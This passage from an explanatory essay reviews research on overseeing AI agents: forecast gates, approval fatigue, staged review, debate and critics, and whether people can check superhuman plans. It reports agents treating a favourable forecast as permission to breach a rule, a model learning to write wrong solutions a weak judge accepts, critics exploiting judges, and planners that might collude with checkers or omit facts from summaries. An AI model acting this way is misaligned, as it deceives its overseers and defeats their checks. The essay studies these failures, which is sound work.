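The enforced gate improved safety for all four models here, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But it used 6.3 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and two models completed noticeably less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models.

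Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe completions in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, but it never requested one, so their content can't have caused the drop. The drop in Qwen's safety score with optional forecasts seems more likely to be real, because the score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points, when the researchers used two other models as the forecaster.

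Agents requested forecasts in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They usually changed their next action after a forecast, but the change corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time. Some agents treated a favourable forecast as permission. One had drafted a compliance report and requested a forecast because filing it would be irreversible. The forecast rated the risk as zero, so the agent filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

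### Forecasts that miss later risks

The researchers also tested the forecasts separately, on recorded tasks with seven models. Each model had to predict whether the current action, or a particular action up to five steps later, would break a safety rule.

Overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well the models detected risky actions, as it was for the probe meant to detect overheating wax. Several models had fairly high accuracy but low recall, the share of risky actions they detected. Their recall dropped sharply beyond the current action, even when their accuracy stayed stable. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged later steps directly.

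This test is harder than predicting the result of a known plan. The forecaster is given only the current action, so it must also predict what the agent will do next. Low recall several steps ahead may therefore reflect wrong predictions about the agent as well as about the computer. A reviewer who approves one action at a time also does not know what the agent will do next.

### Why a reversed forecast can look safe

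In another experiment, the researchers reversed the forecasts. The gate received a message that the action could proceed when the forecaster predicted a violation, and a warning when it predicted none. With Qwen, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of what the agent tries to do. The safety score only deducts points for violations, so an agent that does nothing loses no points. Blocking harmless early steps can also prevent later harm, since an agent can't leak a file it never opened. With Gemini, the reversed forecasts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

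A safety score alone therefore can't show that a forecast is true, because deliberately false forecasts scored higher. Developers also have to compare forecasts with what actually happens and check that the gate lets harmless actions through. SafePred passes part of this test, since its agent completed more tasks and broke fewer rules.

The researchers also altered the forecasts in milder ways. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6 and its completion score fell to 71.9. They take this as a sign that safety gains can survive a corrupted forecast, but the altered forecast still included the forecaster's original judgment of whether the action was risky. The result shows only that Qwen's safety score didn't depend on the explanation. The same change lowered both scores for Gemini.

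The researchers also replaced the forecast with a real trial, in which the system carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Trials were no safer than ordinary forecasts for Qwen, but they raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. Violations remained with both models. A trial can accurately show what one action does and still miss a violation that the available checks don't cover or that a later action causes.

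Agents can also ignore evidence they have already received. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on web tasks where a page showed that the requested action would harm someone. In three versions of the test, a DeepSeek agent always received that page before deciding, yet it confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs. This is a reason to give the final decision to a gate or a person instead of only adding a warning to the agent's input.

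### Whether people catch bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The 248 participants worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

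Participants usually trusted the good plans, but they also trusted most of the flawed ones. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of people said that a flawed plan wouldn't give the right result. That range somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers counted every imperfect plan as one that people should distrust, even a plan for paying off a credit card that gave the right result 78% of the time with no human help.

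The currency task is a fairer test. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the plan always failed unless someone edited it. Although the tutorial had explained this rule, only 11% to 27% of participants distrusted the plan.

Letting people edit the plans raised success in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made good plans worse on average. When setting an alarm, the agent succeeded 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% with edited ones. Checking individual actions helped most in the travel task, where success rose from 6% to 23%. In that task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

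Even when the plan was fully correct, the agent got the task wrong in 235 of 717 cases. He et al. suggest, but didn't test, having the agent run the whole task in simulation first so that people can look at the result as well as the plan. The earlier experiment with shopping chatbots suggests that this would help when the result is a simple fact, such as which itinerary the agent booked.

People can put effort into a review and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found defects much more often in some tasks than in others.

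### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask for permission before each command, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

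A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without checking them, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

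Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 943.

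An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans than to repeated permission requests, which is encouraging for plan previews. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

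People who review finished code show similar habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of changes written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, and the paper concludes that habit explains this pattern better than reasonable trust in an agent that has proved reliable.

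One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The person couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had meant to set.

### Saving review for actions that can't be undone

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for asking people for approval less often, using an assumed model of fatigue. It found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. If an agent takes 300 actions in a session and nine of them can't be undone, asking about only those nine would keep the user far below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught 5% of dangerous commands. But the same testers caught only 17% at the start, so the nine prompts also have to include the information people need.

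*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary permission prompts often show commands instead of their effects. A user might approve a routine command to build a program without knowing that a downloaded component will read a secret key and alter the computer's settings. The paper analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

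YoloFS puts all the agent's changes in a holding area. The agent continues as if the changes were real, while the original files stay as they were. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. YoloFS interrupts the agent only for actions it can't reverse, such as reading a secret key. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them.

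In this kind of review, the user sees what the commands actually did to the files, so the review doesn't need a forecast. Errors in a world model can't mislead the user, who still has to recognise a harmful change. But a holding area for files can't undo a payment or an email once the agent has sent it, so a prediction may be the only preview of such actions.

Claude Code's automatic mode also treats actions differently depending on how easily people can reverse them. It lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, since programmers can usually restore earlier versions, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the mode goes back to asking the user. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they also kept control by setting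 limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

Any system that reserves review for irreversible actions has to predict which actions are irreversible. Fixed rules can cover payments, publication and mass deletion, but they may not cover something like the Python change, which looked like a routine upgrade. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment tested people who were clicking through prompts during other work, so it doesn't show how well people would review a few important decisions with enough time to examine each one.

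## Long plans and plans people cannot follow

A coding agent's user might review a few irreversible actions with full attention, but a hundred-step plan is hard to review even with plenty of time. The later predictions may be wrong, there may be more possible futures than anyone can review, and the user may not understand even an accurate and complete display.

### Errors that grow with the length of a plan

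Suppose each step of a predicted future has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that 100 steps are all right is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

To raise this to 95%, each step would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

Independence is a simplification, because each prediction is the input to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how fast errors can grow as a result. Let $\epsilon$ be the most error the model adds in one step, and $L$ the most by which a step can multiply an error that already exists. Written out in full, the error after $H$ steps is at most

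$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If the model adds at most 1 millimetre of error per step, the limit on the total error after 50 steps is about 10 millimetres for $L = 0.9$ and 1.2 metres for $L = 1.1$. $L$ is below 1 for things that settle down, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and above 1 for a stick balanced on one end.

*SmallWorlds* (2025) found both patterns when it compared four world models. One model's error grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest. So the 13% figure can be too pessimistic for some tasks and too optimistic for others. But a flat error curve isn't always reassuring. The paper suggests that the steadier models gradually lose the details of the situation and rely on what they have learned about how things generally move. A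 reviewer would then see a prediction of what usually happens, with little information about the particular plan.

The planner's scores also become less accurate as plans get longer. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on the error in a plan's predicted total reward. This limit can grow with the square of the plan's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the limit.

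Newer training methods make longer predictions more usable. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, the predictions of a model in the style of LeWorldModel drifted noticeably by step 50 in several robot tasks and were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three examples from the longest tasks. The paper's own model stayed more accurate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 networks where earlier work used five, and limits how far each step can move the prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such methods and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

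### More futures than anyone can watch

Even a perfect world model may predict several possible outcomes for each action. With three outcomes per step, a ten-step plan has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ branches. At two minutes each, watching them all would take 1,968 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Most of these branches are unlikely. If one outcome at each step has an 80% chance and the other two have 10% each, 201 branches contain at most two unlikely outcomes, and together they account for 68% of the probability. A person could watch these 201 in about seven hours, but a rare accident could be in any of the other 58,848 branches.

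The reviewer could instead watch a random sample. If a harm has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ random futures contain no example of it is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, requires

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 2{,}995$$

That is about 100 hours of clips, none of which show harm. A harm with a probability of one in a million would require about three million clips, or more than 11 years of nonstop viewing.

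These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the harm whenever it appears. A reviewer who misses it half the time needs twice as many clips. If the world model never predicts a harm, watching more clips will not reveal it.

### Reviewing a plan in stages

Planning in shorter stretches avoids relying on the prediction for step 100. Suppose the robot stops every ten steps, takes a new image and submits a plan for the next ten. The predictions for each stretch then have an 82% chance of all being right, and errors don't carry over into the next stretch.

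Stopping before each step also greatly reduces the number of possible futures a person has to review. For the ten-step plan, they watch three short clips each time, or 30 in all, because they can skip any future that earlier outcomes have ruled out.

The drawback is that people must step in repeatedly, which many developers already accept. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision it will need, possibly because some agents are better at identifying the cases they are likely to get wrong.

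Staged review works only if the reviewer can still change the plan at each stop. A robot might seal a tank in the second stage, which looks harmless but leaves no safe way to release the pressure in the sixth. The reviewer also relies on the sensors, so an early stage that tampers with a camera could make every later review unreliable.

### Summaries at several levels

A reviewer with 100 steps to check could start with a one-paragraph summary of the whole plan, read a paragraph on each of its ten parts, and open the full steps only where something looks doubtful.

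A world model can also make predictions at several levels. Zidan and colleagues point out that a model that predicts longer stretches at a time reuses its own output as input less often. If ten predictions cover ten steps each and each is 98% accurate, all ten would be right 82% of the time. But a prediction ten steps ahead may well be less accurate than one made a single step ahead, and it may skip the moment when the glass falls.

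Summaries lose information even when nobody means to hide anything. If each level of summary accidentally drops an important fact 5% of the time, the fact has about a 90% chance of surviving two levels. If developers train the planner to get its plans approved and also let it write the summaries, it may learn to omit the facts that would lead to rejection. A separate summariser reduces this pressure but must still identify the details people care about, the same problem raised as an objection to Bostrom's genie.

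Spot checks help to keep summaries accurate. Suppose every plan has one part with a misleading summary, and the reviewer checks the summaries of a random tenth of the parts against the full steps. The reviewer has a 10% chance of finding the misleading summary in any one plan, and about a 90% chance of finding at least one over 22 plans. Spot checks would therefore probably reveal a habit of leaving things out, but they offer little protection against a single disastrous plan.

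### Searching for bad branches

Software can search for the most harmful futures instead of sampling at random, as ReQueST did when it looked for clips with the lowest predicted reward. Suppose a harm appears in 1 in 1,000 random futures but in 1 in 20 of those the search selects. A reviewer would then have a 95% chance of seeing it within 59 clips, or about two hours.

However, if those 59 clips show no harm, the reviewer has learned less than they would have from 2,995 harmless random clips. The shorter review time depends on the search favouring the harm, and nobody can confirm that it does for a harm nobody has thought of. The search may also favour the world model's mistakes, which could lead a reviewer to reject a safe plan because of a predicted accident that could never happen.

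If another AI system runs the search, the reviewer has to trust it to report the worst futures it finds. Engineers can check a reported accident by running the same actions through the world model again, but to catch one that the system found and didn't report, they would have to repeat the search with a system they trust more.

### Critics and debate

An AI critic could read the whole plan and direct the reviewer to its weakest step. In a debate, another AI system defends the plan against the critic, and the reviewer decides which of them is right.

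Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge may need to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate result of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts the answer or points to one result that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that result. If the computation has $s$ elementary operations, the judge has to read at most

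$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For about a million operations that is 23 bits: 20 for the location of the alleged error, two for the inputs to that operation and one for its claimed output.

Neither debater has to be honest by nature, because a lie by one gives the other a way to win. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with a fixed rule for checking any single operation. Reviewers of physical plans have no such rule, so if Bob says the mug will tip at step 41, the reviewer may find that step as hard to judge as the whole plan.

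Experiments with people give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

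The starting point was low partly by design, since about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After the debate, people still chose the false statement more than four times in ten. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3% accuracy. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

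Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

The comparison with a single adviser favours debate, because the researchers made the adviser defend the false answer half the time. People usually consult an AI system that gives the answer it considers best. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used that kind of consultation as a tougher comparison in two studies and found no overall advantage for more structured kinds of help. Its researchers knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than by freely consulting a leading model. But free consultation works well only if the model is honest, and debate is meant for cases where it might not be.

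A critic can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

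The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case. Limiting it to 150 words solved this but left it less room to explain a complicated flaw. A critic of plans might also learn to overwhelm the reviewer with objections, and a reviewer who gets objections to every plan cannot tell which plans are dangerous.

Critics miss flaws even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and tended to reward detail and conventional methods even where these contained the flaw. Reviewing a real plan is harder because the critic has no sound version to compare it with.

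*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simpler question that a weaker judge can check. Two systems that disagree about a robot's plan might trace their disagreement to whether a shelf can hold 40 kilograms, which someone could test. The method requires more good faith than debate, since a deceptive system could steer the discussion towards a question that misses the danger.

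Each of these methods will probably work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier measurements of four kinds of oversight. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

Debate also fails if the critic and the planner cooperate. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a planner could promise a share of its gains to any checker that approves its plan. He thinks each system would need to verify the other's commitment, and that this takes more than human-level intelligence, so the argument applies more to future systems than to today's critics.

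### The dispute over superhuman plans

Yudkowsky also argues that people can't check a superhuman plan at all. A powerful AI system evaluates options that people would never think of, and its actions take effect through a world that people only partly understand. If people couldn't have made a plan themselves, it presumably relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything it will do. He concludes that if people can fully predict an AI system's effects in some field, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

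His example is an air conditioner. A person from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He doubts that safety depends on approving one enormous, incomprehensible plan, since AI systems could contribute through many smaller projects with quicker feedback. He is also unsure whether their knowledge will be so alien, because they may do science in ways people recognise.

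A preview of outcomes partly solves the problem in the air conditioner example. The medieval reviewer couldn't follow the design but could understand a picture of a cooler room. That picture could still be false or incomplete. Many twentieth-century air conditioners used refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and a picture of the room wouldn't have shown that.

Whether checking is easier than finding depends on what the reviewer has to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Confirming that a plan reaches its goal in one predicted future can be just as easy. Confirming that it does no harm in any likely future is more like showing that a number is prime, which requires ruling out every possible factor or knowing a general method that does so. Researchers also check most new ideas by trying them out, but nobody can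 test an irreversible plan before carrying it out. Christiano's argument is therefore most convincing for plans that people can test in small, reversible steps.

### Chess lines that people can replay but not judge

Chess isolates the problem of comprehension, because a program can apply the rules without error and a player can replay every move it proposes. Chess programs, called engines, have been stronger than the best players for many years. According to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), players often adopt a move an engine recommends and then find they can't follow it up.

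Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how hard engine lines are for players of different strengths. If the best move is better than the second-best by $\Delta$, the model gives a player this chance of finding it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Both quantities are in hundredths of a pawn, and $\Delta_0$ is 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If the best move is half a pawn better at each of eight turns, the expert has a 95% chance of finding the whole line and the beginner a 2% chance. From positions in 100 top-level games, Barthelemy concludes that the engine's lines are often too complex for anyone but experts. The estimates come from a formula, not from tests on players, and finding a line is harder than judging one already on the screen.

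Richard Willis tested judgment more directly in *AI debate* (2023), an online exercise in which he played both an honest and a deceptive adviser. In a written debate about which of two moves to play, three readers who posted an answer all chose the weaker move, including one with a strong tournament rating of 2100. The mistake was small because the two moves were close in strength. One less experienced reader had leaned towards the better move, but lost trust in the honest adviser because the adviser's supporting sequence of moves was too long to check. After about three moves, the reader could no longer rule out hidden traps.

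The same reader then questioned two advisers about another position, and came to trust the deceptive one with 75% confidence. Its move turned an advantage of two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. In a proper debate, the honest adviser could have pointed out the capture that refuted the move, but here the advisers couldn't respond to each other and the reader never asked the honest one about it. Even that might not have been enough, because the reader later followed the engine's line for six moves and still couldn't see clearly why the position was lost.

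*Deception Chess* (2023) offers more hopeful but inconclusive evidence from two casual games. In the first, an amateur played against a chess program with advice from one honest and two deceptive people, all stronger players than he was. He won, even though he thought one of the deceivers was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves rather than the people, and found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself, which supports Christiano's view. However, that deceiver had given mostly good advice to gain his trust, and the program blundered before the deceiver could exploit that trust. In the second game, a newcomer with a larger gap in skill ran short of time and made a losing capture that a deceiver suggested and the honest adviser opposed.

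AI-written explanations might help players understand an engine's moves, but current ones are mostly superficial. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed language models positions that followed from an engine's best move and positions that followed from a weaker one, and asked what distinguished the two groups. They then tested each answer on new positions, some of which looked similar but had lost the advantage. One answer from Claude Fable 5 gave only the squares the two queens stood on, which fitted the examples but was useless on the new positions. The model's average score was 3.1%, where 100% means its answers separate good positions from bad ones perfectly.

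The score rose to 29.6% when the model first collected features common in winning positions and then picked those that fitted the case. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from eight models and preferred the new method's 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes an even split. Likewise, an explanation of a robot's plan can fit everything the reviewer is shown and still miss what makes the plan good or bad.

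People can sometimes learn enough to follow a superhuman plan. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that were absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
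|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, these percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 after. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's choice clever after seeing its analysis.

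The improvement is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The learners were among the best players in the world, and they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after studying its ideas. One grandmaster found the right move for an idea before the lesson but failed to apply the same idea in a new position afterwards. A plan reviewer would also have to notice when a plan is bad. The study didn't test this, because the grandmasters studied only lines that AlphaZero recommended.
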